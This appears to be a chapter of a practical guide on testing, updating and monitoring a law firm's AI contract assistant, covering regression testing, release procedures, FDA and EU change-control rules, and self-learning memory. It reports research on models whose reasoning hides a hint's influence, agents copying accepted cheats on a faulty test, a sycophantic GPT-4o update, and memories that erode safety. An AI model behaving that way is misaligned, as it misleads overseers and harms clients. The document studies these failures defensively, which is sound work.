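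*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) measured how often models' written reasoning acknowledges a hint that changed their answer. Young gave 12 openly available models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with various hints that pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and another model judged whether the written reasoning in each case acknowledged the hint's influence. It did so in 69.7% of cases overall, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. The rate was 53.9% when the hint was a professor's opinion and 35.5% when it was a statement that the model had given that answer before.

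A reader who sees only the final answer learns even less. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers.

These percentages depend heavily on the method. A different way of judging the same cases raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. An earlier experiment found a rate of 39% for the model DeepSeek-R1, while Young found 74.8%, perhaps because his hints were more explicit. He also ran each question only once without a hint, so some answers may have changed by chance rather than because of the hint.

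*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises a more basic objection to such tests, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. An explanation that leaves out one influence may still be right about the others. The paper also warns that a model may mention a hint that had no effect, for instance when it compares its finished answer with the hint. Counting mentions can therefore make reasoning seem either less or more faithful than it is.

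The law firm can test for an influence directly by rerunning the assistant repeatedly, as in the earlier example of the missing clause 11. If the assistant usually answers "two years" with the lawyer's remark in the stored input and "five years" without it, the remark probably caused the error, whatever the reasoning text contains.

Recent models also solve hard problems without visible reasoning more often, which the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) lists as one reason oversight is getting harder. But Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that reading a model's reasoning is worthwhile alongside other safety methods, even though it misses some misbehaviour.

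The same is true of an audit, as long as the reviewer checks the reasoning against evidence that the model didn't write. In Dai and colleagues' *Hearsay* exercise, AI readers overestimated the share of their citations that rested on more than the agent's own words by 18 to 55 percentage points. The law firm's reviewer should therefore note who or what wrote each entry that supports an answer. If the assistant wrote that a search had failed, the reviewer can look for the failure in the search tool's log. If it wrote that it had read clause 11, but no text it received contains that clause, the reviewer has found a false statement and a good place to start looking for the error.

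## Updating the system without breaking cases it handled well

Once a reviewer finds the cause of an error, the firm will want to fix it, but any fix changes a system that already handles most agreements correctly. Changes also come from outside the firm, such as a new model from the supplier or a court ruling that makes the playbook outdated. Before each change, the firm needs to find out which agreements the assistant would handle worse.

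### How a better average hides new errors

Suppose the firm tests a new version of the assistant on 1,000 agreements for which lawyers have established the right answers. The old version gets 900 right and the new one gets 930. A comparison agreement by agreement gives this table:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 70 | 30 | 100 |
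| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

The new version corrects 70 errors and introduces 40. Each of the 40 is a negative flip, a case the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is 4.4%, or 40 of the 900 cases the old version got right. Some researchers divide by all 1,000 cases instead, which gives 4.0%, so a buyer who compares published rates should check which method each study used.

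Suppose an update to a legal assistant removes 70 of its 100 errors but introduces 40 new ones. The new errors may do more harm than the 70 old ones did, because the lawyers who check the drafts have learned where the old version tends to fail. If they catch 90% of the errors they expect but only 50% of unfamiliar ones, 10 of the old version's 100 errors reach clients. With the new version, 3 of the 30 familiar errors and 20 of the 40 new ones do. Clients then receive 23 errors, more than twice as many as before, even though the assistant makes fewer errors overall.

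McNemar's test shows whether the gain in accuracy could be due to chance. It uses only the 110 agreements on which one version was right and the other wrong, and leaves out the 890 on which both were right or both were wrong. If the versions were equally accurate, each would be right on about 55 of the 110. In fact, the new version was right on 70 and the old one on 40. The test divides the square of the difference by the total, which gives (70 − 40)² / (70 + 40) = 8.2. A value at least this high would occur only about 0.4% of the time if the versions were equally accurate, so the firm can be fairly sure that the new one is better on average.

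The test doesn't show whether the firm should accept the 40 flips. An update that corrected 30 errors and introduced none would raise the average by the same three points.

### Separating the update from ordinary variation

Because identical requests can get different answers, some of the 110 changes might have occurred without any update. To estimate how many, the firm can run each version twice on the same 1,000 agreements. Suppose the old version succeeds on one run and fails on the other for 50 agreements, and the new version does so for 30. Ordinary variation then accounts for about 40 of the 110 changes, the average of those two figures, and the update accounts for about 70.

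The average is the right figure to subtract. Let *p* be the chance that the old version gets a particular agreement right, and *q* the chance that the new one does. A run of the old version and a run of the new one will differ with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*), two runs of the old version with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and two runs of the new one with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). Subtracting the average of the last two probabilities from the first leaves (*p* − *q*)², which is zero if the versions are equally reliable on that agreement.

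*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) compares how often language models that grade other models' work change their verdicts after an update and when the same version is rerun. For models from the Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families, the rate of changed verdicts after an update was 12, 35 and 14 percentage points higher, respectively, than the average for reruns.

This calculation estimates how many changes are real, but to identify them the firm has to run the same agreement many times. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked three OpenAI models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) the same 900 questions 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably worse if the share of correct answers fell by at least 20 percentage points and the fall was statistically significant after correcting for testing hundreds of questions at once.

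A tester who ran each model once would have seen 175 questions go from right to wrong across all the study's comparisons, but only 87 of these were reliably worse. Eight were reliably better, 26 were practically unchanged, and the evidence on the other 54 was inconclusive. Single runs also missed more than half of the 202 reliable losses, with 105 showing no change and 10 looking like improvements.

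The firm should therefore rerun the whole test, not just the 40 agreements that flipped. If the assistant puts its answers in fixed fields, a program can mark them, and ten runs of each version require little except computing time. When the firm examines an agreement that flipped, it should use only fresh runs, because it picked that agreement for having one success and one failure. If the old version then succeeded in all ten runs and the new one in only five, that would be strong evidence of a real loss, since a difference that large comes up by chance at most about 3% of the time.

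### What happened in real updates

Xu and Wu found reliable losses in every comparison, including those where the average rose. Their questions came from public tests of graduate-level knowledge, difficult mathematics and following precise instructions.

| Update | Test | Change in average score | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
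| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Mathematics | +7.3 points | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Instructions | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 points | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Mathematics | −4.1 points | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Instructions | −3.9 points | 6.7% | 13.3% |

These rates are probably higher than a firm would see in routine work, because the researchers chose tests that the models sometimes pass and sometimes fail. They tested models from one supplier, and only six of the 500 knowledge questions were about law. The study also predates the GPT-6 models.

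Open models can change far more. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) tested five updates within the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families on six sets of multiple-choice, mathematics and programming questions. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The negative flip rate ranged from 2.6% to 55.2%. The highest rate came from an update of Mistral's 7B model. The new version failed 248 of the 449 mathematics problems that the old version had solved, although average accuracy rose by 1.8 points. On one large multiple-choice test, all five updates had rates between 24.7% and 29.3%.

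Each model answered once, at temperature zero. This makes a flip from right to wrong repeatable, but the old version may have been right only because two options were nearly tied. The oldest model dates from 2023, so the study is better evidence that an average can hide large losses than of the rates a buyer should expect today.

The effect of an update also depends on the prompt. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, tested 23 model versions from the Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama families. The models graded how well a passage answers a search query, on a scale from 0 to 3, and the researchers compared these grades with human assessors' grades. With one prompt, the model gave a grade directly. With the other, it rated how well the passage answered a list of prepared questions, and the grade was derived from those ratings.

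With the direct prompt, replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini reduced the share of correct grades from 55.8% to 35.6% on one collection and from 60.3% to 38.7% on another. With the list of questions, the same change raised the share from 39.0% to 45.1% on the first collection and from 50.4% to 51.4% on the second. A firm that had refined its prompt for the older model could easily have concluded that the newer one was worse at grading, when the prompt was at least part of the problem.

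Yu and colleagues report that this update lost 28.0% of the older model's correct grades under the direct prompt, but that figure must be a share of all grades, because a fall from 55.8% to 35.6% correct requires losing more than a third of the correct ones. The true loss was therefore about half of the correct grades. The smallest loss they highlight was 2.3% of all grades, in the update from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash, so minor updates can lose few correct grades. They checked for variation between runs only in the Gemini Flash models, where average scores hardly changed over three runs, and didn't report how often individual grades changed.

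Some losses are only changes of format. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 on Xu and Wu's instruction test under strict marking, but only 0.04 points below when the marking program ignored superficial formatting. A lawyer reading the assistant's note wouldn't mind such a change, but if the firm's calendar program needs "5" and gets "five years", the client may not get a reminder.

*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) reports a similar pattern from a small manual test. The researchers gave 25 programming prompts to seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6, and repeated each prompt three to five times. Code for databases and logins mostly stayed stable from model to model, but output in structured formats often changed. For example, Opus 4.5 wrapped its answers in extra fields, and Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the prompt asked for Python. The tests ran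 on the public chat website, where the researchers couldn't control the settings, and there were too few runs to separate the effect of an update from chance. Still, the test took little effort and exposed faults that would have stopped a real program.

None of these experiments involved contracts, and the rates vary too widely for the firm to borrow one. It has to measure its own.

### A release procedure

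The firm can take each change through eight steps, each with a rule for when to stop the release. It should write these rules down before it tests anything, for the same reason it writes down its thresholds.

| Step | The firm stops if |
|---|---|
| 1. Pin the current version | The service reports a different model version from the one the firm requested |
| 2. Classify the change | Nobody can list every part of the system that would change |
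| 3. Run the regression set and fresh cases | Serious errors exceed the written limit, overall or for any main type of agreement, or the new version fails a must-pass case |
| 4. Have lawyers judge every serious flip | A serious flip is real and the firm can't recognise such agreements in advance |
| 5. Run the new version silently | A serious error appears of a kind that the tests didn't cover |
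| 6. Release it to a small share of agreements | A lawyer confirms a serious error that the old version doesn't make on the same agreement |
| 7. Watch after full release | Lawyers have to correct nine or more of the first 50 drafts |
| 8. Keep a way back | The firm can't restore the complete old version within an hour |

Version pinning means staying on one named model version until the firm has tested a replacement. Suppliers often offer names for specific versions as well as a general name that always leads to their latest model. The firm should request a specific version and check the version name returned with each answer.

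Pinning a model version doesn't prevent faults on the supplier's servers. Chishti and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of three faults in August 2025, one of which sent up to 16% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, although customers hadn't changed their requests. The firm should therefore rerun a few dozen test agreements every week, even when it has changed nothing itself.

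The class of a change determines how much testing it needs. Correcting a misspelt name in the playbook might require only the must-pass cases, while a new model or prompt needs all eight steps. Using the assistant for a new kind of document, or letting it approve agreements without a lawyer, is a new job that needs its own standard. If possible, the firm should change one part at a time. If it replaces the model and the playbook in the same week and the answers get worse, it won't know which to restore.

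A regression set is a fixed collection of cases with known acceptable answers that the firm reruns whenever it changes the system. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends building the set from core tasks and failures the organisation has already seen. It recommends rerunning the set after any change to the model, prompts or search ranking, and after major updates to the reference documents. The new answers can be worded differently from the old ones as long as they meet the same requirements.

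For the law firm, the must-pass cases could include agreement 0417, where a failed search changed the secrecy period from five years to two. The firm should store a record of the failure with the agreement and make the search time out again in the test. Otherwise the search will probably succeed, and the new version will pass without having to handle the timeout.

Chishti and colleagues suggest a separate threshold for each category of risk. In their example, a new model must pass more than 95% of the tests of database code, use the right format every time and commit no security violations. The law firm could set separate thresholds for scanned agreements, foreign law and each of its main clients.

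Repeated use makes a regression set less informative. If the firm adjusts the prompt until every case passes, the final result partly reflects how well the prompt fits those particular cases. The firm therefore also needs to test the change on agreements that nobody used while preparing it, as many as the test-size rules given earlier require. It should keep the answers from the people who write the prompts.

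Next, lawyers examine the flips. They should see the two answers in random order, without knowing which version produced which, because they may otherwise favour the version they are used to. Some flipped answers may be correct and look wrong only because the answer key repeats a mistake in the playbook.

Suppose reruns confirm 22 of the 40 flips and the lawyers judge six of those serious, all on badly scanned agreements. The firm can release the new version and send bad scans to a lawyer. If the six had nothing in common that the firm could detect beforehand, it should keep the old version until somebody finds the cause.

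Silent running means the new version processes the same live agreements as the old one, but only the testers see its answers. The firm must block the new version from taking any action with outside effects, such as sending an email or writing to the shared memory. At 2,000 agreements a year, four weeks would provide about 160. If the versions differ as often as they did in the test of 1,000, a lawyer will need to review about 18 disagreements. The lawyer should also check a random sample of the agreements where the two versions give the same answer, because both versions may be wrong.

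When the firm uses the new version for one agreement in five, it should select the agreements at random, because lawyers who could choose might pick the easy ones. Another four weeks would cover about 32 agreements. If 5% of drafts had serious errors, the firm would have an 81% chance of seeing at least one. For a firm this small, the partial release is therefore a weak test of accuracy. It is more useful for checking whether lawyers understand the new drafts, whether other programs accept the output and what the new version costs. On Xu and Wu's instruction test, for instance, GPT-5.6 Sol processed 36% more text per request than GPT-5.5, including the hidden reasoning that customers pay for, while on the knowledge test it processed 12% less.

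After the full release, the firm counts how many drafts the lawyers correct. If the new version gets 7% of agreements wrong, as it did in the test, the chance that nine or more of the first 50 drafts will need correcting is less than 1%. If it gets 20% wrong, the chance is 69%. A threshold of nine corrections would usually miss a smaller decline, such as a return to the old rate of 10%, so the firm should keep counting after the first 50. The number of corrections may also fall only because the lawyers have begun to skim the drafts.

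To go back to the old version, the firm needs a dated copy of the whole system. If the firm has rewritten the prompt for the new model, restoring only the old model would leave it running with a prompt nobody has tested on it. The firm should rehearse the return before step 6. Going back also restores the 70 errors the new version had corrected, and it doesn't correct the wrong notes clients have already received. The case records show which version handled each agreement, so the firm can find those notes and recheck them.

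The firm should also check earlier notes after a successful update. If the new version corrects 70 errors in a test, the old version has probably made similar errors in real cases, and the lawyers won't have caught all of them. The firm could run past agreements through the new version and have a lawyer examine those where the answer differs from the note the client received.

### Sending risky cases back to the old version

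Each version is right on some agreements that the other gets wrong, so the firm could run both and use the old one where the new one is likely to fail. In the test of 1,000, the firm would get 970 right answers if it always chose the better version, because the old version would handle the 40 negative flips and the new one everything else.

Sending agreements back to the old version can easily increase errors if the selection is imperfect. If the firm sent back 100 agreements at random, it would repair about four negative flips but undo about seven corrections. To gain anything, it has to find agreements that the old version handles better. Selecting those on which the new version has low confidence isn't enough, because many are hard agreements that the old version would also get wrong.

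Sheng and Lu found that, on the large multiple-choice test, the new model's low confidence predicted negative flips well among the questions the old model had got right, with a discrimination of 0.82 to 0.85. But a firm doesn't know in advance which answers the old model gets right. Over all the questions, discrimination fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, not far above guessing.

The researchers also tried sending 10% of cases back to the old model, choosing them by how differently the two versions rated the same text. On school mathematics, this repaired 26.7% of the negative flips but lowered overall accuracy by 0.3 points. On one programming test, it repaired 30.8% and left accuracy unchanged. On another, it repaired 29.4% and raised accuracy by 1.8 points, but that test involved only 17 negative flips. The researchers also picked the signal for each trial after seeing the results. The method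 needs both models' internal probabilities, which suppliers of hosted models often don't provide.

A simpler option for the law firm is a rule that sends bad scans to the old version, if the flips are concentrated there. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) argue in *RADE* that such choices should depend on the consequences of an error as well as its probability. By that reasoning, the firm might use the old version for any question about how long secrecy lasts if the new version is even slightly less reliable on those questions.

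Where an error would be serious, it may be better to run both versions and have a lawyer decide whenever their answers differ. In the test of 1,000 agreements, only one version was right on 110. If a lawyer decided all of these correctly, at most 30 errors would remain, compared with 70 for the new version alone. More than a third of the lawyer's checks would find an error in the new version's answer, compared with about 7% of random checks. However, the firm would have to pay for two models and would still miss any error that both make.

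### When the supplier withdraws the old version

All these arrangements end when the supplier stops offering the old model. Xu and Wu explain that suppliers retire models on published schedules, and that customers have to move to a successor or lose access. The firm should put the retirement date in its calendar on the day it pins a version, and ask for a minimum notice period in the contract.

Before that date, the firm should run the old version on the whole regression set several more times and store the answers, so that it can compare later versions with the one its lawyers know. It should also test at least two replacements, such as the supplier's recommended successor and a model from another company. An open model on the firm's own servers is a useful backup because nobody can withdraw it, though it needs maintenance.

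If no replacement passes in time, the lawyers should take back the kinds of work the new version failed on. The clients' risk is the same as before, so the lack of another system is not a reason to relax the firm's limits. If the new version fails only on foreign-law agreements, the firm can still use it for the rest.

### Frequent updates or long freezes

A firm might update as rarely as possible to avoid repeating so many steps, but it would then keep the old version's faults for longer. If the 1,000 test agreements are typical, using the old version for another year would produce 140 faulty drafts that the new version would have got right, and avoid 80 that the new version would have got wrong. The old version may also have security faults that outsiders have since learned to exploit, such as a tendency to follow instructions hidden in a document.

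Testing frequent updates takes a lot of lawyers' time. Google released four Gemini Flash versions, 3.5 to 3.8, between May and September 2026, according to Yu and colleagues. If the firm tested each version on 100 fresh agreements, and a lawyer spent half an hour on each agreement, the tests would take 200 hours, not including time to review the flips. The lawyers would also have to keep relearning where the assistant fails.

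Skipping a version can reduce the disruption, because some changes cancel out. In Xu and Wu's mathematics test, results changed reliably on 23.0% of questions between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and on 24.0% between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but on only 15.0% between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol. However, a customer who skipped GPT-5.5 would have missed the best of the three models at mathematics.

A firm of this size would probably do well with two or three planned model updates a year. It should correct errors in the playbook as soon as lawyers confirm them, without waiting for a model update, so that clients don't get outdated law. Security faults need a faster process. The firm can run the must-pass cases the same day, release the fix while lawyers read every agreement in full, and complete the other steps afterwards. If the fault could expose clients' documents, the firm should switch the assistant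 off until the fix is ready.

### Approving changes in advance

Planned updates become easier if the people who approve the system also approve certain future changes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers this to makers of medical devices that use AI. Under its final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), a maker can submit a plan for future changes with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the maker can make the planned changes without a new submission for each.

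The plan has three parts. FDA staff explain them in a webinar on an earlier version of the guidance, FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025):

- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance the changed device must reach.
- The modification protocol sets out how the maker will develop, test and release each change.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together, and explains how the protocol reduces the risks.

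A plan is optional and covers only changes that would otherwise need a new submission. Before releasing a change, the maker checks whether the plan lists it, whether the work followed the plan's methods, and whether the results met its performance targets. If so, the maker records the change and goes ahead. Otherwise, the maker has to assess the change under the ordinary rules, which in most cases means a new submission. Changes to the plan itself generally need the FDA's review too.

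An earlier version of the FDA's guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), includes a hypothetical example of software that examines chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves urgent ones up the radiologist's queue. The plan allows the maker to retrain the software to detect more misplaced tubes and to support more X-ray machines. The maker does both, meets the targets and needs no new submission. It then uses the same images to train the software to recognise a collapsed lung. The new feature works as well as the tube detection, but the maker needs a new submission because the plan didn't include it.

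A change can also fall outside the plan if the maker departs from the planned method. In another of the examples, a maker retrains software that recommends ventilator settings but has to use a different standard for the right answers from the one in the protocol. The maker needs a new submission, even though the plan listed the retraining.

The law firm could write a similar plan for its own partners. The plan might allow a newer model from the same supplier if it passes all eight steps, and require a new decision before the assistant reads employment contracts or approves anything unattended. A firm that rents its model can't describe the supplier's changes in advance, but it can decide beforehand which tests any new model must pass. Makers of medical devices built on hosted language models will face the same difficulty. In August, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices with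 generative AI and asked for comments on how to evaluate them before release and monitor them afterwards.

The EU's AI Act also treats planned and unplanned changes differently. Under Article 43, a high-risk system that undergoes a substantial modification needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements. Article 3 defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects whether the system meets those requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation don't count as substantial.

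The FDA's rules and the EU AI Act both reward a maker for planning changes early, but they differ in who reviews the plan. FDA staff examine it before the device goes on sale. For most uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, the provider does the conformity assessment itself, so no outsider has to agree that the planned changes are safe. A hospital or bank that buys such a system should ask to see the list of planned changes and the tests that support it.

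The AI Act can also shift responsibility to the customer. Under Article 25, an organisation takes on the provider's duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. If the law firm offered its assistant to arbitrators for interpreting disputed agreements, it could become the provider of a high-risk system even if it didn't change the software.

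## Letting the system learn from its own work

The release steps work only if the firm knows about a change before it takes effect. An assistant that learns from its own work can change after every agreement it works on.

| Way of learning | How it works | When behaviour can change | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing past cases | The software saves finished cases and adds similar ones to the model's input | On the next similar case | Delete the case and any later cases that copied it |
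| Saving instructions or tools | The model turns past cases into a general rule or a small program and reuses it | On the next case where the software retrieves it | Delete the rule or program and check the work done with it |
| Adjusting to approval | Users' ratings determine which kinds of answer the system gives more often | With the next adjustment | Restore the earlier version |
| Retraining | Training on accumulated work changes the numbers inside the model | When the retrained model goes into use | Restore the earlier model, because the new one has no separate lesson to delete |

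Stored cases and saved instructions leave the model unchanged, so even a firm that rents its model can use them. They are the easiest to delete, but they can change an answer within minutes. Some systems combine several of these methods, such as by storing only the cases that users rated highly.

### Errors that become precedents

If the assistant misreads an unusual clause and no lawyer notices, the software stores an incorrect note. When a similar agreement arrives, the software retrieves that note as an example, the assistant repeats the mistake, and the software stores the new note too. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) measured the effect of such errors by replacing an agent's stored runs with correct ones. The agent did better with the corrected memory under every storage strategy tested.

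A stored case can also mislead when it records a success. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested seven leading models of the time on 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case contained past actions with their ratings, followed by a new request. In 71.8% of cases on average, the models chose an action that resembled the highly rated ones but harmed the user or the business. A medical agent, for example, told a person who had been shot to breathe deeply. The models never chose such harmful actions without the memories. Telling them to treat memories as references reduced the rate to 51.4%. The researchers designed the memories to mislead, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use.

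The change can be sudden. In a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service, the agent behaved safely until round 60, when its safety collapsed shortly after it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested how strongly accepted work influences other agents. The 17 experiments used programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer. Agents could honestly fail that test or report it, or they could cheat by writing code to pass it, which the instructions forbade. Agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

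Marking the cheat as wrong only partly stopped agents from copying it. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. A firm that finds a bad note should therefore remove it from the assistant's memory, not just label it as wrong. Vaid didn't test removal, but only 4 of 68 agents cheated when the record was empty and they had no information about how the system accepted work.

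Warnings were more effective when they came early. When an honest agent warned the team about a cheat that had no label, 20% still cheated, compared with 82% when the record had already marked the cheat as accepted. This is a good reason for a lawyer to check a note before the software stores it.

The results may not apply to contracts, where the assistant can usually answer correctly without breaking a rule. In the experiments, honest code could never pass the faulty test. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of them. The results depend on the model too, as Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

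### Saved instructions and tools

A general rule can spread an error further than a single stored case can, because the software may retrieve the rule for many kinds of agreement. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) explains that deleting the rule may not be enough, because the agent has already handled cases under it, and those cases may later be used to form a new rule with the same mistake.

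Their alternative keeps past cases and outcomes but discards any guidance the model derives from them once the task is finished. In all four comparisons, discarding the guidance worked better than storing it. The gain was largest for Llama-4-Scout on simulated household tasks, where the success rate was 54.7% instead of 26.7%. For the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next, the success rate was 96.0% instead of 92.7%. An error can still persist through the stored cases.

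Saved instructions can also affect behaviour they don't mention. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent summarise strategies from three rounds of ordinary software repairs. With these strategies in its input, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%.

Saved tools can be unsafe when an agent reuses them in a new setting. One agent wrote a program to remove names and phone numbers from customer data, then used it on medical records, where the program left in ages and postcodes that could identify patients. In 25 tests of making and reusing tools, eight models acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. A law firm should test a saved tool again before using it on a new type of document.

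### Learning from approval

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because it had made the model too agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model reinforced users' doubts and anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

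The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in training. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. This early assessment included no figures for how much each change contributed.

OpenAI's usual tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but no release test measured flattery. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well. User approval had also helped to train the model, so the user trial was unlikely to expose answers that pleased people too much.

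OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It could reverse the update quickly because it still had that version.

The law firm could make the same mistake if its assistant counted every draft a lawyer signed unchanged as a success. A busy lawyer may be quicker to sign a short, confident note than one that lists three doubts, so the assistant would learn to leave out the doubts. The firm should have the assistant learn from answers that a lawyer has checked against the agreement, not from signatures alone.

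Memory can bias answers in a similar way without any training. In an example from *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), an agent recommended the option favoured in its memory while acknowledging that another option had better results.

### Retraining

Retraining on recent work can weaken older skills. If the firm retrained a model on a year of confidentiality agreements, the model might get worse at employment contracts, because the same internal numbers support both skills. In *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on their own correct answers to medical exam questions, first in anatomy, then biochemistry, then dentistry. The models' anatomy scores fell as they trained on the later subjects. Penalising changes to the numbers that mattered most for earlier subjects raised the final anatomy scores slightly, from 29.4% to 30.5% for one model and from 68.9%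 to 70.3% for the other.

Safety can decline in the same way. Shao and colleagues tested models that had trained on programming tasks they made up, and all had become less safe, although the training data contained nothing openly harmful. The decline was gradual in two models tested every ten training steps. Extra safety training raised one model's rate of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before it trained on its own tasks.

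Training on a narrow subject can also change behaviour in unrelated areas. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models on insecure code, and the models then misbehaved on subjects other than programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Shao and colleagues point out that the insecure examples in that experiment were chosen deliberately, whereas their own models became less safe through ordinary self-training. Vaid cites several follow-up studies of models that learn to cheat on their training tasks, including *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), as evidence that the cheating can spread to unrelated tasks.

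A firm that retrains a model should test both the work it trained the model on and other behavior, such as whether the assistant still refuses to open another client's file and still reports illegible pages.

### Learning that kept its gains

Some systems have learned from experience without getting worse at earlier work. In *Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an agent attempted each task eight times. A judging model checked for attempts that failed or succeeded for the wrong reasons. The system then compared the attempts, wrote a lesson that included when to apply it, and either merged it with existing lessons or replaced those that conflicted.

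With GPT-5.6 Sol, the memory method Hippo raised success on website tasks from 64.2% without memory to 72.9%, and on software repairs from 81.5% to 88.5%. In a longer experiment, the researchers repeatedly tested the agent on its first 50 software tasks and on 50 it had never seen. After 400 tasks, the agent using Hippo succeeded on 86% of the first set and 82% of the second. Agents using two other memory methods improved at first but ended up doing worse than an agent with no memory. Hippo had kept only 83 lessons, while the other methods had stored 270 and 665.

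When the system repeatedly rewrote its lessons, its success rate on the website tasks fell to 54.6%, almost ten percentage points below its rate with no memory.

Hippo seems to support keeping rules, while Wang and colleagues found it better to discard them. The studies used different tasks and models, and neither tested the other's method. A reasonable reading is that a few rules with clear conditions can help, but a growing number of unchecked ones can do harm.

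These averages can still hide negative flips. *Remember Me, Refine Me* (2025) reports that its memory method corrected 17 of a small model's errors on a tool-use test and introduced two new ones.

### A correction that spread to other clients

On 1 March 2027, the assistant reads an agreement between a drug company and one of its suppliers. It writes in a note that the company must return or destroy all documents when the agreement ends. A lawyer knows that a separate framework agreement lets the company keep one archive copy, and adds this to the note. The assistant stores a general rule: "Where documents must be returned or destroyed, the client may keep one archive copy."

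The correction was right, but the rule is wrong for most clients. A client who relies on it could keep a document in breach of contract. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) describes similar mistakes in two other agents. One applied an instruction outside the limits the user had set, and the other stored its own suggestion as the user's preference although the user had only changed the subject.

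On 22 March, a lawyer finds the sentence about an archive copy in a draft for another client, sees that the agreement contains no such permission, and reports it. Seven colleagues had already deleted the same sentence from other drafts without telling anyone. The firm could have found the rule sooner if a program had counted the corrections to drafts made under each stored rule. The weekly rerun of test agreements might also have exposed it, but only if the rerun used the assistant's current memory.

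The firm has handled about 120 agreements since 1 March. Its case records list the stored entries that the assistant received, so it can narrow the search:

- In 45 cases, the assistant received the rule itself.
- In another 15, it received an earlier note written under the rule.

A lawyer rechecks the answer about returning documents in all 60 drafts and finds the error in ten. Lawyers had already corrected eight of these, but the other two went out to clients, so the firm contacts both clients. Without a record of what the assistant had retrieved, the firm would have had to reopen all 120.

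To remove the rule, the firm does the following:

1. It switches the rule off and stops the assistant from storing anything new.
2. It deletes the wrong notes from memory. If the software stores only signed notes, there are two. If it also stores drafts, there are ten.
3. It checks every rule the assistant has derived from the 60 cases, because one of them may repeat the mistake in other words.
4. It saves a narrower rule in the drug company's own memory, which names the supplier and cites the clause in the framework agreement.
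5. It reruns the 60 agreements and the original one. The sentence must disappear from the other clients' notes and remain in the drug company's.

The firm adds the drug company's agreement and one of the others to its regression set. It also keeps a copy of the deleted rule outside the assistant's memory, because a reviewer may need it years later to explain the two wrong notes.

Restoring the system to its 28 February state would have been faster, but the firm would have lost every good lesson the system had learned since then, and would still have had to recheck the clients' notes. If the firm had retrained the model on the incorrect notes, it would have had to go back to the earlier model and retrain that one without them.

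### How small changes add up

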